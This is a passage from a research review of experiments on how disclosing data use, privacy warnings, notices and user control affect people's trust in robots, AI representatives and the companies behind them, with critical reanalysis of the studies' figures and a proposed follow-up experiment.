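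In the first half of each video, the client is alone with the robot. In the low-transparency version, the robot names only the types of data it has processed, such as heart rate and calendar entries. In the high-transparency version, it also tells the client what it has inferred from them, for example that the client went cycling or jogging early last Friday and that a calendar entry for a date night "might indicate an intimate activity." The robot then asks whether it may use the information in the coaching session, but only in the videos with user control. The client can approve all of the information, none of it or individual items.

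The coach joins them for the second half, and the robot tells the coach about the exercise and the possible intimate activity. A proactive robot volunteers this information, while a reactive one waits until the coach asks.

After each video, participants rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale, including how dependable they found it. They also rated how appropriately it had treated the client's privacy.

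| Transparency | User control | Robot's manner with the coach | Average trust | Average privacy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Proactive | 3.96 | 2.77 |
| High | No | Reactive | 4.10 | 2.94 |
| Low | Yes | Reactive | 4.46 | 4.17 |
| High | Yes | Proactive | 4.81 | 4.75 |

Each feature appears in two of the four videos. To estimate its average effect on trust, we can take the mean of the two videos that have it and subtract the mean of the two that don't:

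transparency: (4.10 + 4.81) / 2 − (3.96 + 4.46) / 2 ≈ 0.25

control: (4.46 + 4.81) / 2 − (3.96 + 4.10) / 2 ≈ 0.61

proactivity: (3.96 + 4.81) / 2 − (4.10 + 4.46) / 2 ≈ 0.11

By this estimate, control increased trust more than twice as much as transparency did. The gap is wider for the privacy ratings, where the same calculation gives 1.61 for control and 0.38 for transparency.

Nilgar and colleagues compared the videos in pairs. Privacy ratings did not differ significantly between the two videos without control, and the researchers concluded that informing people does little unless they also have control. But of the two videos with control, participants trusted the robot significantly more in the one that was also transparent and proactive.

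### Four of eight combinations

The three features can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, but Nilgar and colleagues filmed only four to keep the study manageable. Transparency is high in the two videos that have both control and proactivity or neither, and low in the two that have only one of them. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the difference of 0.25 comes from transparency or from the interaction between control and proactivity.

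If transparency had no effect on trust, the averages would mean that taking the initiative lowered trust in the robot by 0.14 points when the client had no control (3.96 against 4.10) and raised it by 0.35 points when the client had control (4.81 against 4.46). This is quite believable, since people may dislike a robot that volunteers private matters without permission but appreciate the same initiative once they have agreed to it. Half the difference between −0.14 and 0.35 is 0.245, exactly the apparent effect of transparency before rounding.

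The benefit of transparency could also be larger than it appears, if control and proactivity worked badly together and hid part of it.

In principle, the estimate for control has the same problem, since the client has control exactly when transparency and proactivity are both high or both low. But if control had no effect, proactivity would have to lower trust by 0.50 points when transparency was low and raise it by 0.71 when transparency was high. A reversal that large seems unlikely. Participants also ranked the robot's request for confirmation as the strongest influence on their judgements. The finding about control is therefore fairly reliable, unlike the one about transparency.

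### What the client learned, and when

The two levels of transparency were more similar than they sound. Even the less transparent robot named the types of data it had processed, then revealed its inferences in front of the coach. Participants gave their ratings only after that, so they knew about the possible intimate activity whichever version they had watched. The comparison therefore shows only what difference it makes to tell the client first, a narrower question than whether to tell the client at all.

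Neither version mentioned where the data was stored, for how long, or who besides the coach could see it. These are what people in interviews most often wanted to know, so the videos can't show how people would react to a fuller disclosure.

The highly transparent robot also disclosed that it made inferences about users' sex lives from their calendar and heart rate, an unwelcome practice that few people would expect of a wellbeing robot. If disclosure lowers trust when a practice is worse than people had assumed, this disclosure could have lowered trust even among participants who appreciated being told. A robot that said it had inferred only exercise might have been trusted more.

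In the videos with control, the robot asks for permission and the client agrees to share everything, so the coach hears about the same two activities in all four videos. Control therefore raised trust without changing what the coach learned. In one video, the client approves "the information" before finding out what the robot has inferred from it. Participants trusted that robot more than the one that revealed its inferences but didn't ask permission (4.46 against 4.10).

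A provider could gain trust by adding a permission question without changing anything else. That trust is warranted only if the robot would respect a refusal, and participants never saw whether it would because no client in the videos refuses.

### Warnings before sensitive questions

At the science festival in Barcelona, Aryania and colleagues tested a simpler message, a privacy warning. Their robot asked 113 visitors questions so that it could recommend a restaurant and offer them a selfie. The researchers classed questions about a restaurant's theme as low in sensitivity, those about spending on meals as medium, and those about matters such as allergies and disabilities as high. About half of the visitors saw the warning before each highly sensitive question.

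| Measure | With warnings | Without warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to share personal information (1 to 7) | 4.11 | 4.17 |
| Share of low-sensitivity questions answered | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Share of medium-sensitivity questions answered | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Share of highly sensitive questions answered | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Share of all questions answered | 1.00 | 0.995 |

Only the difference for low-sensitivity questions is statistically significant. The paper's abstract says visitors who saw warnings shared more low-sensitivity information, but its results show they shared less. It is strange that warnings about allergies would make people reluctant to discuss a restaurant's decor but not to answer the questions that followed the warnings.

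The last row shows that visitors answered practically every question the robot asked, so they can't have declined 40% of the sensitive ones. The questions branched, so someone with no allergies was never asked to name one. If the scores for each level counted questions that the robot had skipped, the 0.59 and 0.56 would partly reflect how many visitors had allergies or special diets. The significant difference might then come from which questions visitors were asked, and have little to do with how cautious they were.

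The last row is also the clearest evidence about behavior, since nearly everyone answered every question, with or without warnings. In an earlier study by the same group, only 6.2% of participants intended to share information, but 98% did. Visitors who choose to try out a robot at a festival may regard answering its questions as part of the fun.

Average intention to share data was almost the same whether or not visitors saw warnings. Aryania and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people accepted the robot with warnings more, because the questionnaire predicted intentions better in that group. Beliefs about factors such as trust, risk and enjoyment explained 38% of the variation in intention among visitors who saw warnings and 8% among those who didn't. This difference in prediction doesn't show that visitors who saw warnings were more willing to share.

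Trust in the robot predicted intention to share only among visitors who had seen warnings. Perhaps the warnings led people to consider how much they trusted the robot when deciding whether to share, as one might expect if trust matters only once someone recognises a risk. Each group had only about 55 people, so this explanation is no more than a promising idea. None of the study's ten hypotheses about the warnings concerned the average level of trust.

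### Telling people and asking them

The form of a disclosure might matter as well as its content. In an experiment described in *Towards Understandable Transparency in Human-Robot-Interactions in Public Spaces* (2024), 53 people met a robot in a virtual library and learned about its use of their data from posters, the robot's tablet or the robot's speech. They found all three understandable and useful, and had no preference among them. The other experiments are therefore unlikely to have had weak effects only because they used the wrong medium, although a sample of 53 could be too small to detect a moderate preference.

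Other participants preferred speech. Those in Nilgar and colleagues' study ranked it first for both receiving information and giving permission. In Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos (2025), *From Framework to Reliable Practice*, 35 students and staff at a Norwegian college tried a robot receptionist that invited them to enter a name and email address. Several suggested that the robot say aloud that it complied with privacy law.

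About 85% of those who answered rated the robot receptionist favourably for data privacy, and about as many did so for cybersecurity. There was no comparison group, so the ratings can't show whether the robot's openness about data caused them to be favourable. Visitors also couldn't check the robot's cybersecurity in a few minutes at a reception desk. They had read an information sheet from the college beforehand, so they may well have been rating the college.

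A robot could also let people ask their own questions. Grasso, Willamowski and Park (2024), in *Investigating limits and effectiveness of privacy conversations*, studied this for service robots in an office. They saw potential in such conversations with both physical robots and virtual agents, but the agents' technical limits made the conversations less effective, and people sometimes preferred to talk to a human. An employee who wants to know whether a manager can read the transcripts might reasonably prefer an answer from a person who can be held accountable for it.

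Sakai and colleagues tested dialogues in which a small robot called CommU asked permission to use people's personal information. According to Aryania and colleagues' summary of the two experiments, reminders improved people's understanding of how their data would be used, but didn't significantly increase their sense of safety or agreement. Notifications from the robot increased the share of people who gave permission. Adding the reason for the request made no significant difference, possibly because the reasons weren't persuasive enough.

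These results fit the coaching videos, where asking for permission also seemed to achieve more than giving an explanation. But people who give permission don't necessarily trust the robot. They may agree because refusing a polite robot feels awkward, much as people in the social-actors experiments gave kinder ratings to the computer that had taught them.

### Explaining what the robot is doing

Explanations of a robot's behavior seem to affect trust more readily than explanations of its data use. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) varied how well a robot explained its actions and how easily people could read its intentions. Both significantly affected people's trust in the robot's performance and their moral trust in it. Questionnaires about trust in a robot can therefore detect the effects of information, at least information about what the robot does.

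Xu and colleagues had 92 people, mostly students, talk to a small humanoid robot called NAO, which sometimes failed to respond. For one group, the experimenter then opened a screen that showed the robot's camera view and whether it had detected their face. A second group saw how confident the robot was that it had understood their words. A third group saw both displays, and a fourth saw neither.

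Participants who saw the camera view were less worried about privacy than those who didn't (2.62 against 3.22 on a seven-point scale). Those who didn't see it may have imagined something more intrusive than software looking for a face. But the benefit faded when participants also saw the speech display, perhaps because two displays made them more aware of how much the robot was recording.

Average trust in the robot was 5.58 with the camera view and 5.41 without it, not a significant difference. The speech display made almost no difference (5.48 against 5.51). People's privacy worries eased, but their trust did not clearly rise. The displays showed what data the robot picked up, but not where the data went. One participant would "definitely love" to interact with the robot if its operator was reliable, which no display could establish.

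### Disclosure without control

Perhaps disclosure changes trust so little because people gain little from learning about a practice they can't refuse. An employee who hears that transcripts go to a cloud service, and that the only alternative is to skip the coaching, has another worry they can do nothing about. Similarly, the older people in the developer's story refused to share any data until they could choose who received it.

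The coaching videos are the best evidence for this explanation. Without control, the more transparent robot scored only 0.14 points higher on trust, and that gain could have come from the robot being reactive rather than from its transparency. Control was associated with a much larger gain in trust.

However, the videos can't show that disclosure raises trust once people have control. Control may raise trust by itself, as it seemed to when the client approved information without seeing it, and disclosure may mainly help people use their control well. For example, someone who learns that a food allergy counts as sensitive health information might delete that information but trust the robot as much as before. A study that measured only trust would not detect this benefit.

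### Small effects and small samples

An experiment with small groups can miss a real effect. The transparency difference of 0.25 points in the coaching videos is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Researchers need about 390 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. With about 55 in each, as in the warning experiment, they have an 80% chance only if the true difference is more than half a standard deviation.

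The smaller studies give imprecise estimates. The warning experiment is compatible with anything from a decrease of almost half a point in the intention to share to an increase of a third of a point. Xu and colleagues' camera view could plausibly have changed trust by anything from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of about 0.5. These ranges are far too wide to show that disclosure has no effect.

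Sample size was less of a problem for Nilgar and colleagues, because all 200 participants rated all four robots, and comparing each participant's own ratings removes much of the noise. Their problem was the choice of videos, which more participants would not have solved.

Larger samples would probably show that disclosure affects trust in the robot, but the effect would probably be modest, since an average gain of a full point on a seven-point scale would have been hard to miss even in these studies. The people in the Cambridge workshops seemed to expect an effect larger than a fifth of a standard deviation.

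The average can also change little when individual ratings change more but in opposite directions, because some people had assumed a better practice and others a worse one. In that case, ratings should be closer together after a disclosure, because everyone is then judging the same practice. Trust ratings in the coaching videos varied very slightly less with high transparency (standard deviations of 1.24 and 1.31, against 1.34 and 1.35). This difference is in the predicted direction but far too small to count as support, particularly as everyone had heard the inferences before rating their trust.

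### Trust in the robot or in its provider

The coaching study, the warning experiment and Xu and colleagues' study may also have missed the effect because they measured trust in the robot, while the provider mostly decides what happens to stored data. In Söllner's survey, the quality of a provider's communication predicted trust in the provider but not in its system. Scales that apply questions about a company to a robot, like the one used in Barcelona, make it even harder to tell what people were rating.

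Participants in the coaching study disagreed about who owned the robot. When Nilgar and colleagues asked them, 97 chose the coach, 86 chose a third party, and the rest chose either the client or joint ownership by the coach and client. The videos contain no information about ownership. Participants who thought the coach owned the robot may have seen little harm in its sharing everything with the coach, but those who thought an outside company owned it had another recipient to worry about. A question about trust in "the provider" would have meant different things to these two groups.

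Control also depends on the provider, but it raised trust in the robot. This suggests that people don't keep data handling entirely separate from their opinion of the machine. However, the robot itself asked for permission in the videos, so participants could have seen it as polite without thinking about any company. If the client had changed the same setting on a company's website, trust in the robot might not have risen.

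The identity of the provider also complicates these findings. Participants in several of the studies first signed a consent form, and the organisation responsible for their data was usually a university or research institute. Even the groups that heard nothing about data use from the robot had therefore received some information about it, from an organisation that most people have little reason to fear. One of Xu and colleagues' participants said the robot had gained nothing personal except the sight of their face and the sound of their voice. An employee who talks about burnout to a robot owned by their employer has much more to lose.

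The importance of control has the most direct support of the three explanations. Small samples must also be part of the explanation, since most of these studies could not have detected a modest effect. The idea that disclosure mainly affects trust in the provider is plausible, but these experiments barely test it.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Suppose several employers introduce the same wellbeing robot, and researchers randomly assign each employee to one of four groups. Before the first session, the robot tells two of the groups which company transcribes their speech, how long it keeps the transcripts and whether a manager can read them. The other two groups get only the consent form, which everyone reads. Within each pair, one group can delete any session or stop it from leaving the robot, and the other can't. The robot otherwise behaves the same way with all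 four groups.

After a few weeks, employees rate their trust in the robot and then answer the same questions about its developer and their employer. The researchers also record what employees delete and how much they say. Some of the employees with control over their data should see a deletion take effect, for instance when the robot no longer remembers a story they removed.

If the effect of disclosure depends on control, disclosure should raise trust among employees who can delete their data and have little effect on the rest. If earlier studies were too small, disclosure should slightly raise trust in the robot whether or not employees can delete their data. If researchers have been asking about the wrong party, disclosure should raise or lower trust in the developer or the employer, while trust in the robot stays about the same. More than one of these could happen at once, so both the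 four groups and the separate questions are needed.

With about 800 employees, the researchers could detect an overall disclosure effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They could also detect whether disclosure works better with control than without it, but only if the two effects differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. They would need more than 3,000 employees to detect a difference half that size.

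Few laboratories could arrange that many sessions with a physical robot. Researchers could start with an assistant on employees' own computers to test whether disclosure depends on control and whether it affects trust in the employer. They would still need a robot to test whether a friendly voice and a few gestures make the same disclosure easier to accept. The voice and gestures may have had this effect when Vitale and colleagues compared their robot with the kiosk.

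## Experiments with privacy notices, labels and AI assistants

Most of the robot experiments measured trust in the robot, so they hardly tested whether explaining data use changes trust in the company behind the robot. Marketing researchers usually measure trust in the company. Their experiments with websites, advertisements and AI customer service show that telling people how their data is used can raise or lower trust, and that even a reassuring notice can lower it.

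### Notices that work like bulletproof glass

In *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, Brough, Norton and colleagues (2022) found that most of the managers they asked expected a privacy notice to make customers feel more secure. In the experiments that followed, formal notices instead lowered people's trust and their interest in buying. The title compares customers to a visitor who notices bulletproof glass in a house and starts to worry about the area, although the glass makes the house safer.

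The team also ran a field study with a financial services firm. David Norton explains in Fisher College of Business' *Online privacy notices* that significantly fewer people enrolled when the firm prominently displayed detailed privacy protections. They were making a real decision, so the effect isn't limited to imagined purchases.

Unwelcome practices can't easily explain the result, because notices did harm even when they emphasised objective protection and even when they left out anything that might worry people. In the simple rule about assumed and revealed practices, w is any worry that comes from mentioning data at all. These experiments are good evidence that w can be large, unless people had somehow assumed even better protection than the notices described.

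Notices did no such harm when people already had a reason to distrust the company. *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (Beck and Sanwal, 2023), an interview with the researchers, describes notices as helpful in that case. This fits the rule too, since people who already distrust a company have the most to gain from reading about its safeguards.

People also lost interest in buying when privacy information was conspicuously missing. Norton gives the example of an entry in Apple's App Store stating that the developer hasn't provided details of its data handling. In the other experiments, people who saw no notice were more interested in buying than people who saw one, so leaving out the notice without drawing attention to it did the company no harm. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would have held the missing information against the company in both cases. Real customers seem to do so only when someone points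 out that it is missing, and nobody does that for an office robot that came without a notice.

### Six words of goodwill

The researchers found a remedy in what they call benevolence cues, such as "We care about protecting your privacy!" The cue made up six of the 22 words in one of their notices. According to the interview by Beck and Sanwal, people in one experiment were more interested in buying when they saw a notice with a cue than when they saw no notice.

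Norton's explanation is that customers have to believe both that a company can protect their data and that it wants to. His team found that some Fortune 500 privacy policies emphasised the firm's competence and others its commitment to acting in the customer's interest. These two qualities correspond closely to ability and benevolence, two of Mayer and colleagues' grounds for trust. The experiments suggest that ordinary notices do little to convince customers of a firm's benevolence.

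But a provider can write those six words whether it deletes transcripts or sells them, so whether the added trust is warranted depends on which provider a person happens to use.

The researchers didn't systematically test the length of notices or how easy they were to find. In an unpublished study, showing people the notice before or after a description of the product made no significant difference. An employer probably couldn't avoid the problem just by moving the robot's explanation to the end of the first session.

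### What people think a notice promises

Kirsten Martin's *Do Privacy Notices Matter?* (2016) found a similar effect in a factorial vignette study, where mentioning a formal privacy notice lowered trust in the website. Researchers in such a study write many short descriptions by combining details at random, then estimate how much each detail changes people's ratings. The Daily Dot quotes Martin's conclusion that "the mere introduction of formal privacy contracts decreases trust".

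Trust also fell when the website broke informal norms about people's information, even when it had followed its privacy notice. People were judging the website by what they thought it should do. An employer that reads coaching transcripts could therefore lose its employees' trust even if its notice allows it to read them.

Many people also don't know what a notice allows. According to Aryania and colleagues, Kirsten Martin argues that people think notices protect them more than they do and believe that notices already include their own expectations. The argument draws on two vignette studies published in 2015 as *Privacy Notices as Tabula Rasa*. Participants rated either whether online tracking met their expectations or whether it complied with a privacy notice. They tended to read their own expectations into the notice, as if it were a blank slate.

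People think privacy notices protect them, but they trust a website less when a notice appears. These findings are compatible because people can assume that a notice promises protection and still be made uneasy by the reminder that one was necessary. For example, an employee who sees a link to the robot's privacy notice might become slightly warier and also wrongly assume, without clicking, that managers can't open the transcripts. The employee would then trust the employer less than before, but still more than the employer deserved.

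The evidence for clearer privacy notices is disappointing. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested "best practices" for simplifying privacy disclosures and found that they changed neither people's behavior nor their comprehension, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. Waldman (2018), in *Privacy, Notice, and Design*, studied how the design of privacy policies affects users' choices, and warns that supposedly user-friendly designs don't always help. Walsh, Piwek and Ramokapane (2026), in *Three Systemic Problems With the Privacy Notice Ecosystem*, point out that companies describe identical functions in inconsistent language, so what a person learns from one notice may be little help with the next.

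### Data flows people object to

Telling people why they are seeing a particular advertisement is more specific than giving them a general notice about a company. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John tested when this puts people off. They asked 149 people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether Facebook should use each of 30 ways of choosing advertisements. People objected more to the use of information from other websites than from the same website (3.05 against 4.58), and more to the use of information a company had inferred about them than information they had stated (3.11 against 4.08).

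Drawing on Nissenbaum, the researchers compare this to norms among friends. Someone may happily tell two friends about trying to lose weight, but object if one friend tells the other, or if a friend guesses it and says so.

In one experiment, 449 people browsed films online and saw an advertisement for an invented bookshop. In another, 348 people filled in a shopper's profile and saw an advertisement for an art gallery. Some saw a message explaining how the advertisement had been chosen, and others saw no message. Everyone rated their interest in visiting and buying from the shop on a seven-point scale.

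| What the message revealed | Interest with the message | Interest without a message |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the same website | 3.56 | 3.87 |
| Clicks on another website | 2.83 | 3.87 |
| Facts the person had stated | 3.10 | 2.96 |
| Facts the company had inferred | 2.52 | 2.96 |

Only the messages revealing the two unwelcome practices had a significant effect compared with no message. Revealing the use of clicks on another website lowered interest by about 0.6 standard deviations, and revealing the use of inferences lowered it by about 0.3.

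Kim and colleagues came close to a proper test of the rule, because they asked separate groups beforehand how acceptable each practice was. The two practices differed in acceptability by 1.85 points in the bookshop experiment and 1.01 points in the gallery experiment, and the difference in interest was also larger in the bookshop experiment. The researchers didn't ask what people had assumed, but those who saw no message reacted much like those who learned of an acceptable practice. They may have assumed the practice was acceptable or not thought about data at all.

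The researchers' explanation is that unwelcome practices make people care more about privacy than about personalisation. This is plausible, but the paper reports the same estimate of that indirect effect, −0.17, for three studies with different participants and measures. At least one of these figures is probably a copying error, so the experiments are better evidence for the overall effect than for the explanation.

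These results concern interest in a shop, which is only loosely related to trust in it. In another of the studies, Facebook users opened the explanation of an advertisement in their own feed and classified what it said. Interest in the advertised company was higher when the practices described were more acceptable, but this association was significant only among people whose existing trust in Facebook was above 3.56 out of 7. The study did not assign advertisements at random, and every participant saw an explanation, so it can't show whether giving an explanation was better than giving none.

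Two field experiments tested the effect of telling users what their product recommendations were based on. Both took place on websites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points, and these members tend to trust the company more than other customers do. On one site, with 9,079 users, changing the title above some suggested products from "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" raised the click rate from about 9% to 10%, and people spent more time and money on the products. On the other site, with 1,862 users, the wording "based on what you've shared with us" raised the click rate from 8% to 12%, but spending didn't change significantly.

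These are among the clearest cases of disclosure helping a company, but the longer titles also said that someone had picked the products for the shopper, which could attract clicks from people who don't care about their data. The titles also left out anything else the company did with the same information.

A complete disclosure about a robot like VITA couldn't be as reassuring. VITA infers an employee's mood from their face and sends their words to other companies, and people in these experiments disliked both practices.

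### Labels, warnings and control

Labels for connected devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, are similar to nutrition labels on food. For *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?* (2021), Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked 1,371 people to judge individual lines of a proposed label. Participants saw more risk in a device if its maker sold their data, and were more willing to buy one if the maker didn't keep or share their data. Their willingness to buy didn't always match the risk they saw, sometimes because they expected a safer option to be less convenient.

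Positive privacy information on a label made people more willing to buy, whereas positive information in Brough and colleagues' notices made them less willing. Everyone who judged a label was already thinking about privacy, so any worry caused by the subject itself affected positive and negative information equally. Brough and colleagues instead compared people who had seen a notice with people who had no reason to think about data. Labels may therefore work best in a shop where every product has one, because no single maker then raises the subject.

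In *Data Privacy* (2017), Kelly Martin, Abhishek Borah and Robert Palmatier studied transparency together with control. In their experiments, a company's mere access to personal data made people feel violated and lowered their trust. Transparency and control could reduce this harm. They also studied share prices after data breaches involving 414 public companies, and surveyed customers of 15 companies. Breaches hurt the companies' performance, and a breach at one company could affect its rivals.

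Kirsten Martin, in *Privacy Governance for Institutional Trust*, argues that inappropriate further uses of people's data damage trust in the online market as well as in the company responsible. If this also applies to robots, a careful developer's reputation would depend partly on how careless developers use data.

Control also matters in warnings, according to research that Aryania and colleagues review. Krol and colleagues found that people shared less on web forms when warnings mentioned threats to privacy or security, and that the most effective warnings let people choose which items to remove. Epstein and colleagues found that strong warnings about terms of service reduced sharing more than weak ones, and that making people click increased the effect of both. The warning that websites commonly use had no effect.

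Other warnings failed. Junger and colleagues asked 100 people for personal details, and 43.3% gave information about their bank account despite being warned. Zhang and colleagues found that people using mobile websites shared more about their social media accounts when a cue showed that the site lacked a trusted security certificate.

These results don't establish how warnings affect trust. A person who shares less after a warning may have come to distrust the company, or may appreciate its honesty but see no need to give it a phone number.

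### Sharing information with an AI

In *Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust*, Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli (2024) measured trust in the company directly. In two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 people in total, they compared giving personal information to an AI with giving it to a human employee. They used the same trust scale as Kim and colleagues did for Facebook, with statements about whether people trust and rely on a brand and find it honest and safe.

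In one experiment, 188 people imagined calling their bank about interest rates and telling a representative about their savings. Those who imagined an AI representative trusted the bank less (5.07 against 5.60). In another, 301 people imagined giving their contact details to a new company, and trust was 4.04 with an AI and 4.54 with a human. Both differences are a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

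The researchers' explanation begins with the idea that people don't see an AI as a social partner. They assume it will pass what they say to the humans behind it, and therefore imagine a larger audience. A larger audience makes them feel more exploited, and people who feel exploited trust the company less. With the estimates from the experiment on contact details, the effect along this route is:

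0.58 × 0.72 × (−0.38) ≈ −0.16

The imagined audience was 0.58 points larger with an AI. The sense of exploitation rose by 0.72 points with each extra point of audience size, and trust fell by 0.38 points with each extra point of exploitation. Multiplied together, these figures give a drop in trust of about 0.16 points, roughly a third of the 0.50-point drop in trust in the company with an AI. Much of the rest may have little to do with data, since people in one of the pilot studies considered an AI representative less competent and much less warm than a human.

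The scale for audience size was also flawed, because it ran from "a few people" to "several people", which are not opposites. Participants in this experiment rated their trust before answering the questions about audience and exploitation, so people who already distrusted the company may have imagined a larger audience.

In the same pilot study, people dealing with an AI imagined a similar-sized audience whether they gave it their contact details (3.68) or only asked about special offers (3.87). People dealing with a human imagined a smaller audience when they gave their details (2.89) than when they asked about offers (3.58). Perhaps people expect a person, but not an AI, to be discreet with private information. The study is too imprecise to confirm this, since the effect of sharing details didn't differ significantly between the AI and the human.

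The researchers also ran two search advertisements for an invented financial adviser in June 2021. One invited people to share financial information with "our AI" and the other with "our people". About 2% of those who saw the human version clicked on it, compared with 0.9% for the AI version. The clicks were real choices, but there were only 31 of them, about 23 for the human version and 8 for the AI version. People may also simply have preferred human advice about money.

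Sundar and Nass found that people respond to a computer itself rather than to its programmers. Work by Lefkeli and colleagues suggests that this changes when people share personal information, because they start to think about who else will receive it. In one of their pilot studies, 164 students wrote down what they had thought when a chatbot or an employee asked them for personal information during a past call. The researchers used ChatGPT to count the responses and found that 73% of the students had thought about who might receive the information.

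People who distrust a company may still share information with it. In earlier experiments reviewed by Lefkeli and colleagues, people often told a machine more than they would tell a person, because they didn't expect it to judge or embarrass them. A company that uses an AI to collect information could therefore get more of it from customers but lose some of their trust.

### A promise and a human face

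One of these experiments tested something close to what the robot studies left out. Lefkeli and colleagues had 484 people imagine telling an invented financial company about their savings. Half of them also read that the call was end-to-end encrypted and that the company wouldn't share details of the call with third parties. The table shows participants' average trust in the company.

| Representative | No promise | Promise of confidentiality |
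|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.96 | 4.66 |
| Human | 4.85 | 5.09 |

The promise raised trust by 0.70 points, about half a standard deviation, when the representative was an AI. With a human representative, the gain was only 0.24 points, small enough to be due to chance. People who dealt with the AI had imagined a larger audience, and the promise reduced that imagined audience from 3.98 to about 3.1. The result fits the rule well, since those who had assumed the worst practice gained the most trust from learning of a better one. This time the researchers had also measured something close to that assumption, the size of the imagined audience.

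For comparison, transparency in the coaching videos was associated with a gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation in trust in the robot. The difference doesn't show that disclosure does more for trust in a company, because the coaching robot revealed that it had guessed at the client's intimate activities, whereas the financial company disclosed only reassuring information. Participants in the financial study were also told to imagine that the call was confidential, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe the company. Real customers would have to decide, and they might notice that encryption keeps out eavesdroppers but doesn't keep the company itself from accessing the call.

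The promise also left out details that users of today's AI assistants might ask about, such as whether the company keeps the conversation or trains its models on it. An updated experiment could vary those two facts separately, along with whether the assistant processes speech on the user's device.

Appearance affected trust at least as much as the promise did. In another experiment, 297 people read about an invented dating app that would match them using their answers to 40 questions. The matchmaker was a human expert, an algorithm, or the same algorithm with a humanlike picture. Among people who had first recalled an ordinary time when they gave a company information, trust in the app's brand was 3.27 with the plain algorithm, 4.48 with the humanlike one and 4.39 with the human.

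The picture raised trust by 1.21 points, though it changed nothing about the data. This supports the worry that a robot's friendly manner could improve people's opinion of a provider they know nothing about. Each group had only about 50 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The picture's advantage largely disappeared among people who had first recalled a time when a company exploited their information. Their average trust in each of the three matchmakers was between 3.57 and 3.84. A friendly face may therefore raise trust most among people who haven't had a bad experience, or aren't thinking of one.

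### Explanations of voice assistants

Seymour and Such (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss?*, distinguished trust in voice assistants from trust in the companies that sell them. They surveyed 1,314 users and varied how much the assistants did online and how they explained this. Explanations about privacy eased privacy concerns, but explanations about trust worsened trust concerns. Trust in the companies seemed independent of the explanations.

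This seems to contradict the experiment with the financial company, in which two facts about a phone call raised trust by half a standard deviation. One difference is that the financial company was invented. Participants knew nothing else about it, so a promise of confidentiality was a large part of what they could judge it by. Most users of voice assistants already have an opinion of Amazon or Google, and an explanation of how a speaker works adds little to it. The explanations also covered the device's functions more than the company's promises.

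If this is correct, disclosure should affect trust in an unknown robot developer much more than trust in an employer the staff have known for ten years.

Users in Seymour and Such's study also distinguished between online functions from the assistant's own company and those from other developers. This distinction resembles the objection in Kim and colleagues' research to information from other websites. A provider that mentions "the cloud" without naming the companies involved leaves out a distinction people care about.

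### Where disclosure helped and where it hurt

The table compares the main results. The second column is mostly guesswork, because researchers rarely asked people what they had assumed.

| What people learned | What they probably assumed before | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company has a formal notice describing its protections (Brough and colleagues) | Nothing in particular | Trust in the company, interest in buying | Lower |
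| The same, from a company they had reason to distrust (Brough and colleagues) | Poor protection | Interest in buying | No harm |
| A notice says the company cares about privacy (Brough and colleagues) | Nothing in particular | Interest in buying | Higher in one experiment |
| A website has a privacy notice (Martin) | The website follows ordinary norms | Trust in the website | Lower |
| An advertisement uses clicks on other websites, or inferences (Kim and colleagues) | Something less intrusive | Interest in the advertised shop | Lower |
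| A loyalty site uses clicks on the same site (Kim and colleagues) | Much the same | Clicks on products | Higher |
| A device's maker won't keep or share data (Emami-Naeini and colleagues) | It might do either | Willingness to buy | Higher |
| An AI representative's call is confidential (Lefkeli and colleagues) | The AI passes details on | Trust in the company | Higher |
| How a voice assistant works online (Seymour and Such) | Varied with experience | Trust in the device and its seller | Mixed for the device, little change for the seller |

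Every disclosure of an unwelcome practice lowered trust, and most of the specific, reassuring facts raised it. Formal notices were the exception, because they lowered trust even though they described protections. A provider with good practices would probably gain more trust by telling people one relevant fact, such as that managers can't open the transcripts, than by announcing that it has a privacy policy. But a provider with bad practices can also choose its most flattering fact, as Milgrom's seller does.

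### From a web page to a robot

The direction of these effects probably carries over to robots better than their size does. People object to inferences and to outside recipients because of norms about who should know what, which predate websites. The families who refused to let the robot Haru share a child's wishes with a toy company were applying the same norms.

The effects may well be stronger with a robot. People see so many notices online that they pay them little attention, and a researcher on the bulletproof glass study told Beck and Sanwal that they expected notices to do less harm as they become more common. A robot that explains its data use aloud at the first meeting is much harder to ignore. Its explanation is also more personal, because it would tell an employee that software had scored their facial expression, whereas participants in the web experiments learned that someone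 had tracked which films they clicked on.

A robot's face and voice could have the opposite effect. If a humanlike picture can raise trust in a brand, a robot that remembers last week's story might do so too, and might soften the impact of an unwelcome disclosure. The comparison between the robot and the kiosk gave this some support. But participants in the picture experiment only formed a first impression of an invented app and did not use it for a month.

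Clicks and purchases have no good equivalent in an office. An employee may feel less free to stop using a robot than a shopper does to close a web page.

The bank or shop in these experiments was also a single company, whereas an office robot has several providers. One disclosure could affect trust in each of them differently. If the robot told employees that it deletes audio immediately but lets managers read summaries, they might think better of the developer and worse of the employer.

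## What providers disclose and what the law requires

In most of the experiments, researchers wrote the disclosure themselves, so it was short and usually clear. In real life, providers write the disclosures. Auditors have compared these with privacy principles and, more recently, with the data that products actually send. Such audits show what a careful user could have found out, but not whom users trusted.

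### Robot companies' privacy policies

Chatzimichali, Harrison and Chrysostomou (2021), in *Toward privacy-sensitive human–robot interaction*, looked for the privacy policies of 15 companies with consumer robots in 2019. Five had published none, and two had one that covered only their website. The other eight, including iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and SoftBank, which makes Pepper and NAO, had policies that covered more than their website.

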